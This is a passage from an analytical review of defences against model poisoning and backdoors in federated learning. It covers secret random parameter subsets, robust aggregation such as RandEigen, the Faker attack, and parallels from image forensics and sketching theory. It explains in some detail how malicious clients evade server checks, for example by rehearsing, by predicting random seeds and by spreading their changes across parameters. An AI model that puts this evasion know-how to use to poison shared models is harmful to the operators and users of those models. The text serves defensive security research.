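A server can also ignore the parameters and run the submitted model on clean examples. Passing this test conflicts most directly with an untargeted attacker's goal, because a model that classifies the examples well isn't doing the damage the attacker wanted.

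But the server needs suitable examples. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that earlier work succeeded with sets of hundreds of examples, and that an operator might use public data or ask its employees to volunteer data. They also warn that a server may overfit to a small set reused over many rounds.

BaFFLe, a defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko review, relies on the clients' data instead. The server combines all the submissions into a new global model, then sends the old and new models to some clients, who compare the two models' accuracy on each class. If the new model looks suspicious, the server discards the whole round, so a single attacker can cause every client's submission to be thrown away.

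Backdoors are the larger problem, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. In the first experiment in the table above, the poisoned local models averaged 57.8% on ordinary images and the honest ones 57.6%, so a check on clean data would have slightly favoured the attackers.

### Averages with a proved limit

Robust averaging limits how far attackers can move the combined update, whatever they submit, without having to identify every attacker. Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. A robust average is guaranteed to be within β × σ of the average of the honest updates, for some factor β.

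For simple methods, such as taking the median of each parameter separately, β grows with √J, so it is on the order of 1,000 for a million parameters. For stronger methods, β does not depend on J. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* showed that these stronger methods lost their advantage in practice, because servers had to split long vectors into short chunks to make the computation feasible, and an attacker could bias every chunk.

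Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, remove the need for chunks. Their method, RandEigen, works like this:

1. Multiply every update by the same random matrix, which compresses it from J numbers to about 100 × log J. A million numbers become roughly 1,400, and distances between updates stay nearly the same.
2. Find the direction in which the compressed updates vary most.
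3. Remove updates at random, with a higher probability the further they lie from the average along that direction. The furthest one always goes.
4. Repeat with a new direction until the largest variance settles or a preset limit stops the loop, then average the surviving updates in full.

DnC removes outliers in a similar way, but it uses a random subset of the parameters, while each of the 1,400 numbers in RandEigen's compression combines all million parameters.

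RandEigen uses randomness mainly for speed. It was about 15 times faster than an earlier strong method on vectors of 1,000 numbers, and more than 300 times faster at around 9,000. But Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the random draws in advance, so this public defence still relies on the same kind of secret as SPP. A matrix that turns a million numbers into 1,400 maps a huge number of possible changes to zero, and an attacker who knew the matrix could choose one of those changes to avoid detection.

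The proof covers attackers who make up at most one twelfth of the clients, a much smaller share than the 20% in the main Faker experiments. Its factor is β = √20 × (2/ε + 2), where ε is the attackers' share. At one twelfth, the guarantee allows a shift of about 116 standard deviations, on average over the random draws. This bound is very loose, but it is useful because it stays the same for a billion parameters, where √J is over 31,000.

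In experiments, RandEigen did far better than its proof requires. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, an attack designed to defeat strong aggregators cut accuracy on MNIST to about 10% for two earlier aggregators, while RandEigen kept it at 93.4%. On BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, RandEigen kept accuracy at 92.7%, while the earlier methods fell below 50%. However, the attack exploits a fixed threshold that the earlier methods use and RandEigen doesn't, so this evaluation has the same weakness as SPP's.

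Lee and colleagues also point out that an attack might do harm without moving the average much in any round. Yue and colleagues built an attack like this, Trapsetter, which steers the server towards a model that is close to the honest one but performs badly. In their tests it did 5–15% more damage than the best existing attacks.

### How public defences compare

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is broader, but it includes neither MESAS nor RandEigen. Across eight model-poisoning attacks on MNIST, average accuracy was 92.0% with FLTrust and 83.3% with DnC. Krum did worse than plain averaging, with 58.4% compared to 62.4%. FLTrust also came first on CIFAR-10. Backdoor attacks on MNIST succeeded 18.8% of the time against FLTrust, 53.2% against DnC and 76.7% against plain averaging.

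When clients' data differed, only FLTrust kept about 80% accuracy under model poisoning across the two datasets, and the next best defences reached about 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for this setting, which is the normal one for phones and hospitals. FLTrust's lead also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark, which omits Faker, an attack that defeated FLTrust.

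Yue and colleagues likewise found that every defence they tested failed somewhere, so they combined several. One hybrid applies each available rule in every round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 clean examples. The other, which needs no clean data, passes the outputs of several rules to a final rule that filters them again. With 30 clients whose data differed, both hybrids kept the average drop in accuracy well below ten percentage points, even when attackers made up 30–50% of the clients.

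FreqFed, a defence that clusters updates after a frequency transform, resisted a backdoor attack and an untargeted attack separately, but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. The hybrid defences withstood the mixed attack, but took about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per run on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 seconds for single rules.

### Rehearsal, and ways to combine the approaches

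Supporters of hidden subsets rightly reply that an attacker can rehearse against a fixed public test. The attacker can train an honest model to learn what normal scores look like, simulate a round with data from the clients it controls, and keep altering its harmful model until the simulated server accepts it. It loses only computing time when an attempt fails. Better search methods would make rehearsal more effective, and Krauß, König and colleagues (2024) work on automating the adaptation in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*.

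An attacker who tests an update before submitting it can predict the result less reliably under MESAS than under a fixed threshold, because the result depends on other clients' submissions, which the attacker may not see. Checking a hidden subset of parameters adds uncertainty even if the attacker sees those submissions.

A server could combine hidden random subsets with public tests that are hard to pass together. It could compute COUNT, VAR, EUCL and COS on a fresh random subset of each layer as well as on the whole layer, and compute MAX on all the parameters, since a sample can easily miss the largest change. It could also draw its clean examples at random from a larger pool in each round, which should reduce overfitting and make it harder for attackers to rehearse the test.

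Using more tests would cause more false alarms. If twelve independent tests each wrongly reject 1% of honest models, together they reject about 11%. To lower that rate, the server would have to widen its tolerances, which would give the attacker back some of the room the extra tests took away.

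## Whether a subset shows more than the full score, and what it costs in accuracy

Adding hidden subsets to a set of public tests helps only if a model can look normal when scored on all its parameters but abnormal when scored on some of them. Wang and colleagues expect this of Faker's models, because the attacker tunes all the parameters together and the server then scores only some of them. They do not estimate how large the difference between the two scores should be. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses only the standard theory of random sampling and suggests that the difference is usually too small to notice in a model of realistic size.

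### How far a random sample strays from the whole

If an attacker matches the reference model's L2 norm, the differences dⱼ = wⱼ² − rⱼ² sum to zero over all J positions, where wⱼ and rⱼ are the submitted and reference parameters at position j. When the server sums dⱼ over a random fraction f of the positions instead, the expected total is still zero, because every position is equally likely to be sampled. Sampling therefore adds noise to the score but no bias, and the server can catch this attacker only by chance.

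The total has a standard deviation of about √(f(1 − f)) × √(Σ dⱼ²), where the sum runs over all J positions. The reference model's own squared norm on the sample is about f × L(r)². Dividing the first by the second gives the typical gap between the two squared norms, as a share of the reference's:

Relative spread ≈ √((1 − f) / f) × √(Σ dⱼ²) / L(r)²

The gap between the norms themselves is about half of that.

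Even a drastic attack produces a small spread. Suppose all the reference parameters have about the same size, and the attacker sets a random four-fifths of them to zero and multiplies the rest by √5, which keeps the full norm the same. Measured in units of one squared reference parameter, dⱼ is −1 for each erased parameter and +4 for each enlarged one, so the average of dⱼ² is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. Then √(Σ dⱼ²) is 2√J and L(r)² is J, so the spread is 2/√J when the server checks half of the parameters.

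| Parameters in the model | Half checked | A tenth checked | A hundredth checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 60% | 200% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 11,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

An attacker could thus wreck a million-parameter model, and a random half of its parameters would still have almost exactly the right length. When f is small, the spread depends almost entirely on how many parameters the server checks, rather than on the size of the model.

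The same reasoning applies to Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Both are computed from sums over the parameters, and a large random sample estimates each sum closely.

### How much honest models vary

Honest submissions differ from the reference by far more than the 0.1% that would still let a server detect a 0.2% discrepancy. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) trained a network intrusion detector across ten simulated oilfield sites, each with a different mix of traffic. The server computed a reference update from its own clean data, much as in FLTrust. In the first six rounds, the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference, and the longest was 2.07 times as long.

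Because of those differences, a tight limit rejects many honest updates. A limit of 1.5 times the reference length rejected 43.5% of them, a limit of 2.5 rejected 9.2%, and a limit of 3.5, which Aljumaily and colleagues adopted, rejected 0.9%. Their model has only 2,319 parameters, which should favour sampling. But even there, the drastic attack described above would typically change the norm on a random half of the parameters by about 2%, which is too small for a server using the 3.5 limit to detect.

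Uneven data can also leave an attacker closer to the middle of the range than some honest clients. In an experiment in *Coward* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, the malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients and did not stand out among them.

Checking only about 100 parameters would make scores depend more on which ones the server draws, for honest clients as well as attackers. If parameter values follow a bell curve, scores on 100 parameters drawn from a large model have a spread of about 35% for the drastic attack and about 17% for an honest update with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the reference. A test on such a small sample would catch some attackers but also flag many honest clients.

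### When a sample does reveal more

The sampling argument assumes that the attacker has spread its changes over many parameters. If a few parameters dominate the sum, the average over a random subset can be far from the average over all parameters. Suppose one enlarged parameter accounts for half of the submission's squared norm, and the attacker has shrunk everything else to compensate. A random half of the parameters then has a squared norm 50% too large if it includes the enlarged parameter and 50% too small if it doesn't, so the server detects the discrepancy in both cases.

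Sampling by layer can also expose an attack. Suppose the output layer normally accounts for a tenth of the model's squared norm. The attacker doubles every parameter in that layer, which raises its part from 0.1 to 0.4, and multiplies all other parameters by 0.82, which lowers their part from 0.9 to 0.6 and keeps the total the same. A random half of all the parameters looks normal because it contains both groups in nearly the usual proportions, but the output layer has twice its usual norm. The two-multiplier version of Faker should fail a test of that layer. The server doesn't need to keep the choice of layer secret, since it could detect the same change by scoring every layer openly, as MESAS does.

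A submission exactly on the server's limit would fail about half of all draws, however large the model, because the slightest fluctuation decides whether it passes. An attacker who knows this only has to leave a margin below the limit. For a million parameters with half of them checked, 1% is ample.

A server could also draw many subsets from the same submission and measure how much the scores vary. The scores of Faker's models would presumably vary more than those of honest ones, since their individual dⱼ are larger. But that variation only estimates Σ dⱼ², which the server can calculate exactly from all the parameters. The sum might be a useful additional metric, though an attacker could learn about it too.

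### Changes that no subset reveals

Some changes leave a metric the same on every possible subset, so that drawing again, or drawing fewer positions, achieves nothing.

The norm ignores signs, so an attacker can flip the sign of any parameter, for example from 0.3 to −0.3, without changing its square. Then dⱼ is zero at every position, and the norm matches the original on every sample. Yet flipping the signs of half the parameters in a neural network would almost certainly ruin it.

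Euclidean distance has a similar limitation. The submissions (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3) are equally far from the reference (2, 2, 2, 2) on every pair of positions, because every number in both is off by exactly 1. If the reference is the global model, a server can't use distance to tell an honest update from its exact reverse, which would undo the training.

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Multiplying a whole model by 100 leaves the score unchanged on any subset, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

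Using the norm and cosine similarity together closes these particular gaps, since flipping signs changes the cosine and scaling changes the norm. A model that matched the reference on both metrics for every subset, including subsets of one parameter, would have to be the reference model. But to pass a check on large subsets, an attacker only needs a model that matches approximately, and a great many harmful models will.

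### What SPP's results leave unexplained

According to this analysis, SPP should have had little effect on Faker, but SPP brought nearly every error rate back to what it was without an attack.

ShieldFL is the hardest case to explain. It relies on cosine similarity, and Wang and colleagues describe a version of Faker made for it, in which the attacker multiplies the entire local model by a large number, usually larger than the number of clients. They point out that this does not change the measured similarity, and it does not change the similarity on a random half of the parameters either. Yet with SPP, the error rate on MNIST fell from 0.90 to 0.09. A length check would have caught a hundredfold enlargement, but it would have caught it on the full model too. The main experiments generally used two multipliers instead of one, so the attack may not have scaled every parameter equally, but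 that would barely show on a random half.

FLTrust's recovery is puzzling for a related reason. To pass FLTrust, Faker requires a cosine similarity above zero, and all its multipliers are positive. When the attacker compares the poisoned model with its own honest one, every term in the sum of products is a positive multiplier times a square, so the similarity is positive on every subset. The server instead compares the poisoned model with the server's own reference model. But if it compares whole models, which share a starting point, most of their parameters should agree in sign, and a random half should almost always give a positive similarity.

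In the norm-clipping experiment, each model's norm on a random half of the parameters is about 71% of its full value. The lower limit was 80% of the upper one, so a server that kept its old limits would have rejected every model that used to pass, even one right at the upper limit. The server presumably adjusted the limits, but Wang and colleagues do not say how.

New limits could explain the recovery if they happened to fall between the honest and the poisoned scores. If the half-sample scores are the full scores on a smaller scale, the same limits, scaled up, would have separated the models almost as well using all the parameters, and the improvement came from choosing better limits.

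The reported error rates might have another explanation. The server might have drawn whole layers or blocks instead of individual parameters, or added a step that the paper does not describe. In some of the small networks, the output layer may also have carried an unusually large share of the norm, but that would explain little. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units has about 25,000 parameters, 330 of them in the output layer. Even if the attacker enlarged that layer enough to add half of the reference's squared norm, and shrank the rest evenly, the spread on a random half would be only about 5%. The reported error rates could still be right, but the stated mechanism can't account for them if the server drew positions uniformly.

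### What random projections preserve

Work on compressing updates supports the sampling argument from another direction. RandEigen's compression step is a random projection, which turns J numbers into k random mixtures. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, prove how faithful the compressed version is. With M clients, choose k to be at least

(18/ε²) × (M + 2 ln(2/δ))

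Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all squared norms and all squared distances between submissions stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of their true values. For 50 clients, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, this takes about 4,400 mixtures, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. The bound is cautious, since the typical error in any one squared distance with that many mixtures is about 2%.

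Zuo and colleagues applied 4,096 mixtures to Krum and three other distance-based rules, using three image datasets and four standard attacks. Krum's running time fell from about 8 seconds to less than a quarter of a second. Accuracy was usually within a few percentage points of the original rule's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An attack stopped the original rule from converging in 11 of 128 comparisons, and the compressed rule failed in the same 11 and no others.

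A compressed score that reliably accepts the honest models a full score would accept also accepts the attackers that the full score would accept. The same should be true of a large random subset, except that it can miss changes confined to a few parameters. A projection includes every parameter in its mixtures, so it does not have that weakness. (It doesn't suit rules that inspect each parameter separately, because the mixing destroys the information they need.)

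*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with no server, in which each client compares short random summaries of other clients' models before deciding which models to download in full. The summaries preserve distances only for models that their senders fixed before the random draw, because an attacker who knew the draw could hide a change from them, as with RandEigen's matrix. Keeping the draw secret until the models are fixed removes this weakness. This makes the summary as trustworthy as the full test, but it doesn't make the summary reveal more than the full test does. The test error stays within 0.003 of what the filter achieves on full models.

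DnC's sample of 10,000 coordinates is probably also large enough to estimate distances between updates to within a few percent, provided no small group of coordinates dominates. This makes it more likely that DnC's good results come from the way it finds outliers.

### Random feature selection in image forensics

The strongest evidence that hiding part of a test can work comes from image forensics, where an analyst tries to tell whether someone has altered a photograph. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, studied a detector that uses only a small random subset of the hundreds of numerical features available to it. The attacker knows the full list of features, the type of detector and the training data, but doesn't know which features the detector uses and can't submit trial images to find out. The attacker therefore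 alters the image until it fools a detector that uses all the features, hoping it will also fool the real one.

#### The theory

Suppose the features of manipulated images vary around an average u, and those of original images around −u. Both groups have the same covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best detector is a weighted sum of the features with weights Σ⁻¹u, and it flags an image as manipulated when the sum is positive. Its accuracy depends only on z, the sum's average over manipulated images divided by its standard deviation. At z = 4, it misses about 3 in 100,000 manipulated images and wrongly flags the same fraction of originals.

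A detector that uses only k of the n features has less evidence to go on. Its value is

z_r = √η × z

where η (eta) is the share of the full detector's z² that the chosen features retain. If the features are independent and equally informative, η is just k/n.

The attacker moves the image's features by the shortest route towards the full detector's decision boundary. The attack strength α says how far. At α = 1 the image lands on the boundary, and at α = 1.2 it goes 20% further. For independent features with equal variance, the subset detector's value under attack becomes

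z_att = z × η(1 − α) / √(η + α²η² − 2αη²)

A negative value means the detector misses more than half of the attacked images. The next table applies these formulas to a full detector with z = 4.

| Share of evidence kept, η | Error without attack | Missed detections, α = 1.2 | Missed detections, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

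Using half of the features reduces accuracy only slightly but still misses 78% of attacked images. Using a tenth lowers the miss rate to 60% but has a 10% error rate when nobody is attacking. In this model, at least half of attacked images go undetected for any α above 1, and an attacker who distorts the image more can undo most of the defender's improvement.

#### Why related features are harder to attack

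When the features are independent, all of the protection comes from what Chen and colleagues call scale mismatch. The attacker moves each image just far enough to fool the full detector. That is not far enough for images with a disproportionate share of their evidence in the chosen features. Moving the images further solves this for the attacker, which is why α = 2 works so well for the attack in the table.

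Correlated features add an angle mismatch: the attacker pushes in the wrong direction for the subset. For example, two features might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Their averages are 1 and 0.5 for manipulated images and −1 and −0.5 for originals. The best weights for the pair are then about 1.67 and −0.83. The second weight is negative because the full detector uses the second feature mainly to cancel noise in the first.

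An attacker with α = 1.2 moves a typical manipulated image from (1, 0.5) to (0.28, 0.86). The full detector's sum is now 1.67 × 0.28 − 0.83 × 0.86, or about −0.25, so it accepts the image as original. But the subsets still show signs of manipulation. A detector that uses only the first feature gets 0.28, which is still positive, and one that uses only the second gets 0.86, which looks more manipulated than the 0.5 before the attack.

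The general formula covers both kinds of mismatch:

z_att = z × (η − θ) / √(η + θ² − 2ηθ)

θ (theta) measures how strongly the attack works against the subset detector. For independent features, θ equals αη. When θ is zero, the formula reduces to √η × z, the value without an attack.

Chen and colleagues simulated 300 related features and found that using fewer of them reduced missed detections much faster than it did with independent features. The effect was strongest when all the features had similar variances. For small subsets, the attack pointed almost at right angles to the useful direction, so making it stronger hardly helped the attacker. With very few features, errors rose again because the detector could no longer tell the two groups apart even without an attack. Replacing the random features with random projections of all of them made no particular difference to security, but selecting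 features requires less computation because the detector can skip the rest.

#### The experiments

For real photographs, the researchers used 686 features that describe how neighbouring pixels differ. They trained two detectors on 1,400 images and tested them on 600. One was for adaptive histogram equalisation, which strengthens contrast region by region, and the other was for median filtering, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of a small square around it. With all 686 features, both detectors were right every time without an attack and wrong every time under attack.

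The most realistic attack changed the pixels themselves and took about two hours per image. Against detectors that used 20 random features, averaged over 100 different draws, the results were:

| Manipulation | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 0.013 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| Median filtering, 3 × 3 pixels | 0 | 0.29 to 0.59 |

The ranges reflect how far the attacker went past the full detector's boundary. False alarms stayed near zero even with ten features. This trade-off is much better than the one in the table for independent features, and a likely reason is that the features here are related.

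In some cases, a large subset was enough to help the detector. When the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation and let the attacker alter the features directly, the detector began to miss histogram equalisation less often once it used fewer than 400 to 600 of the 686 features, depending on the strength of the attack. This is the best available evidence for checking as large a share as SPP does.

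Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, tried the same idea with features learned by a neural network. The attacker targeted the original network and did not know about the random selection. The table gives accuracy (%) for two of the tasks, where 1,728 is the full set of features. FGSM and PGD are standard methods of making small, misleading changes to an image.

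| Features used | Resizing, no attack | Resizing, FGSM | Resizing, PGD | Contrast, no attack | Contrast, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,728 | 98.0 | 0.6 | 31.5 | 80.5 | 91.8 |
| 600 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 16.4 | 80.5 | 91.5 |
| 200 | 97.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 81.5 | 91.6 |
| 30 | 97.0 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 88.0 |

(The figures under attack count only manipulated images, so they can be higher than the figures without one.)

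In resizing detection, using only ten features greatly improved resistance to attack but lowered accuracy by three percentage points. With 600 features, about a third of the total, the detector did barely better than the full one against FGSM and worse against PGD. Random selection was unnecessary for detecting contrast changes. The attack had already failed against a detector with all 1,728 features because Barni and colleagues had retrained its final layers on different data.

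*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports a similar result for other randomised defences. Each defence it studied was no less robust when converted into a fixed version, so the protection had come from something other than randomness. Hiding the choice may still help in image forensics, where an attacker who knew the 20 features could target them directly. But the result means that a test of a hidden subset should compare it with the same subset made public and with a retrained detector that hides nothing. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran those comparisons.

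### Why parameters are not like image features

Researchers chose the image features because they separate original photographs from manipulated ones, and some can do this almost alone. A detector using one random feature caught about 80% of images with equalised contrast and 70% of those with median filtering. A single parameter of a neural network, by contrast, gives almost no evidence of whether someone has poisoned the model.

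The image detectors also learned new weights for every subset from labelled examples of both kinds of image, which is where angle mismatch comes from. A server that uses SPP gets only scale mismatch, because it applies the same formula to whatever parameters it draws, and the norm, distance and cosine similarity don't account for how parameters vary together. The server could in principle train a separate detector for each draw, but it would need realistic examples of poisoned models, including models from attackers not yet seen.

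A malicious client is also in a stronger position than someone who alters a photograph, because it can set every parameter to any value. Someone altering a photograph can change only its pixels, and each pixel affects many features at once. The client's position corresponds to the attack in which features were altered directly, which produced more missed detections than the attack on pixels.

Failure is also a bigger setback for a forger than for a malicious client. Chen and colleagues suggest that a 40% success rate may deter a forger who needs one particular image to pass. A malicious client facing SPP can try again in the next round, so the same rate would still leave many poisoned models in the average.

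Finally, parameters far outnumber image features. With independent, equally informative features, z grows with the square root of their number, so a detector that has z = 4 with 300 features would have z = 231 with a million. If the attacker still goes 20% past the boundary and the server checks half the parameters, z_att is about −45, and the server misses the attack almost every time. To bring missed detections down to 60%, the server could check no more than about 30 of the million parameters. Its false-alarm rate would then be 10%, so it would reject about eight of 80 honest clients in every round.

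## Whether the attacker can learn the choice or prepare for all choices

A test on 30 parameters out of a million would depend completely on secrecy. An attacker who knew which 30 the server would check could give them honest values and set the other 999,970 to anything. Even if the server checked half of the parameters, an attacker who knew which half could still set the other 500,000 freely. Openly checking every parameter is safer than checking a subset the attacker knows.

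For SPP's draw to surprise an attacker, six conditions have to hold:

- The server draws the subset after the last submission arrives.
- Nobody can change a submission after the draw.
- The attacker can't predict the random numbers.
- The people who run the server are honest.
- Attackers learn little from whether the server accepts a model.
- The server draws a new subset in every round.

Wang and colleagues' procedure covers the timing and the redrawing. The other conditions depend on how the operator builds the system.

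### Timing, random numbers and the operator

Phones finish training at different times, so an operator might want to check each submission as it arrives. If the server checks the same subset for every client and reports each result immediately, some attackers can submit early so that their accomplices can use the results to adjust their own submissions. The server can avoid this by waiting for the last submission or by drawing a separate subset for each client. Separate subsets don't work well with Krum, which needs the same positions from every submission.

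The server also has to score the same copy it later combines. In federated learning this is easy, because clients upload the whole model. It is harder for an auditor who asks a model's owner for the values at certain positions, since the owner can report honest values and deploy a different model. That auditor needs a commitment, a cryptographic record that prevents changes after submission.

The huge number of possible subsets protects the server only if its program can produce them. If the random number generator starts from a 32-bit seed, it can draw only about 4.3 billion different subsets, whatever the size of the model. An attacker who guesses the seed, perhaps because the server uses the time or the round number, can reproduce the draw. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiments, and if an operator copied such code unchanged, anyone could compute the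 subset. Some generators are predictable even with a good seed. For example, anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of Python's standard generator can work out all the later ones. Cryptographic generators, which every major operating system provides, solve these problems with almost no extra computation.

A dishonest operator could use the secrecy of the draw to exclude a particular client. If an honest client fails 5% of draws, a server that redraws up to 50 times has a 92% chance of finding a subset that the client fails, and nobody outside can tell that it redrew. The server could rule this out by publishing a commitment to its seed before the clients submit anything and revealing the seed at the end of the round, but an insider could then leak the seed before submissions close. Mixing in a public random value that appears only after they close would stop a leaked seed from revealing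 the subset in time. In a large model, redrawing would rarely work anyway, because a client would score almost the same on one random half of the parameters as on another.

### Why a fixed secret subset wears out

Suppose a harmful model passes the check on a randomly drawn subset with probability p. If the server draws a new subset each round and the attacker keeps submitting much the same model, the model's chance of passing R rounds in a row is pᴿ. For p = 1/2 and R = 10, that is about 0.1%.

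If the secret subset never changes, the same attacker has a 50% chance of passing all ten rounds, because a model that passes once passes every time. If 20 attackers collude and try 20 different models, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly pass, and all 20 can make the same kind of change from the next round on. A fixed subset therefore becomes less effective over time, even if the attackers never find out which parameters are in it.

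When the server redraws the subset each round, an attacker who passes one round learns nothing about the next subset. How much redrawing helps depends heavily on p. The table gives the chance of passing every round.

| Chance of passing one draw | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
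| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An attacker who spreads its changes over a large model can get much closer to 100% than in the last row. In the drastic attack described earlier, which erases four-fifths of a million parameters, the norm on a random half typically differs by only about 0.1% from the value expected from the full norm. An attacker who stays 1% below the server's limit is therefore ten standard deviations from failing. Its chance of failing any one draw is below one in 10²⁰, and the chance of failing at least once remains negligible over thousands of fresh draws.

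Repeated testing also makes an honest client more likely to fail at least once. If the server expels clients after a single failure, an honest client that independently fails 1% of draws has a 63% chance of expulsion within 100 rounds. But if the server never expels anyone, twenty attackers who each have a 1% chance of passing each draw would get about 20 harmful models accepted over the same period. Expelling clients only after several failures is a sensible compromise, provided attackers fail clearly more often than honest clients with unusual data.

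### What acceptance and rejection give away

Attackers can often learn the server's decisions without being told, because every client receives the next global model and can look for signs that its own submission influenced it. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* that an opponent who can alternate between supplying data and trying out the model may be able to infer that a poisoned sample got past the paper's secret test for screening training data.

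Attacks on KIDS, a system that detects malicious network traffic, show how valuable such answers can be. Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed KIDS, which closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Its method is public, but each installation has its own secret key, which determines its model of normal traffic. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) showed that an attacker who can get feedback from the detector can recover the key with only a small number of requests. The paper presents realistic attacks for two settings and concludes that KIDS lacks the security its designers claimed.

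Anagram, another intrusion detector, is a closer parallel to SPP because its randomised version uses a secret mask to process each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that an attacker can recover the mask after a short period of interaction. The attacker can then evade the detector more easily than if it had no randomisation, just as a leaked subset would be worse than a full check. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

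These attacks worked because the secret stayed the same while the attacker collected answers. A federated client gets only one answer per round, and under SPP the subset that produced it is no longer in use by the time the client receives it.

#### A limit on fixed linear tests

A theorem about data compression makes the difference between fixed and fresh secrets more precise. A linear sketch multiplies a vector of n numbers by a matrix with r rows, and the r resulting numbers are used to estimate properties of the vector. Sampling parameters is a linear sketch in which each row of the matrix has a 1 at the position of a sampled parameter and zeros elsewhere.

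Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the matrix but can submit vectors and use earlier answers to choose later ones. Each answer is either 0 or 1, like a server's decision to accept or reject. The sketch's owner has to answer 0 if the vector's length is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B, and may give either answer in between. Hardt and Woodruff proved that this attacker can defeat every linear sketch by finding a distribution of vectors on which the answer is wrong a constant share of the time. The number of queries grows only polynomially with r and B. The theorem holds even if r is almost as large as n and the owner has unlimited computing power. Roughly, the answers reveal which directions the matrix measures, and the attacker can then change the vector in directions it doesn't measure. The survey *The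 Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) still uses the result to show an inherent weakness of linear sketches.

The theorem doesn't give a practical number of queries, but later work gives a better idea of one. CountSketch is a linear sketch for finding the largest entries of a vector. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can defeat its usual estimator with about as many queries as the sketch has numbers. The paper also presents a modified version that withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of the sketch's size. Ignoring constant factors, a sketch of 1,000 numbers would withstand about a thousand queries with the usual estimator and a million with the modified version. Twenty malicious clients would collect 10,000 answers over 500 rounds. If these figures carried over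 to model screening, the design of the score could determine whether a fixed secret stayed safe until the end of training.

Adding noise to the answers can hide a secret by making them satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output reveals about hidden data. Hardt and Woodruff point out that their theorem rules this out as a permanent solution, because no linear sketch can answer questions of this kind correctly for polynomially many queries, with or without noise.

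Redrawing avoids the problem. Hardt and Woodruff mention that other researchers had proposed using a new matrix each time, but explain that this may be impossible for a system that compresses a stream of data, because it may know the original vector only through the sketch. A server that holds complete models can redraw at any time. The theorem also supports redrawing, because the attack needs up to r rounds in which the attacker learns from earlier answers. With far fewer rounds, the owner could use a separate block of rows in each, and polynomially many queries would no longer be enough if the matrix's entries were drawn independently from a normal distribution.

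#### What redrawing leaves exposed

Drawing a fresh random subset hides which parameters are checked, but an attacker can still learn the server's limits and what honest models look like. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that randomised classifiers reveal too much of this information.

In their simplified example, each item has N features, each either 1 or 0. The known legitimate item has all ones, and the known malicious item has all zeros. For N = 10, a classifier that checks a single feature accepts half of all random attempts, while one that checks five features chosen at random accepts only 1 in 32. But an attempt that passes the five-feature check is more likely to match the legitimate item exactly, with a chance of 1 in 32 compared with 1 in 512 for the single-feature check. The defender can't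 separate an exact match from the legitimate item by retraining on the same features.

Sethi and colleagues also cite an earlier result on choosing between classifiers at random, which found that equal probabilities are best against targeted attacks, but that not randomising at all is best against an attacker who will accept any item that passes. A client that wants to damage the global model in any way it can seems closer to the second kind of attacker. The result concerns ordinary classifiers, so it may not apply directly to parameter checks, but it is a reason not to assume that more randomness is always better.

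### Preparing for the average draw

A standard way to attack a randomised defence without learning its secret is to simulate its random choice many times and optimise against the average result. An attacker doesn't need this simulation against SPP, because sampling adds noise to the score but no bias. Tuning a model to the full score, as Faker's attacker does, in effect already prepares it for the average draw.

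In image forensics, the average is harder to attack because the analyst trains a new detector for every subset of features. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how many features the real detector used. The attacker trained 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets of that size, then altered the image's features until the detectors' average verdict changed. The experiment favoured the attacker by allowing direct changes to the features and by using features without normalisation, for which random selection gives less protection.

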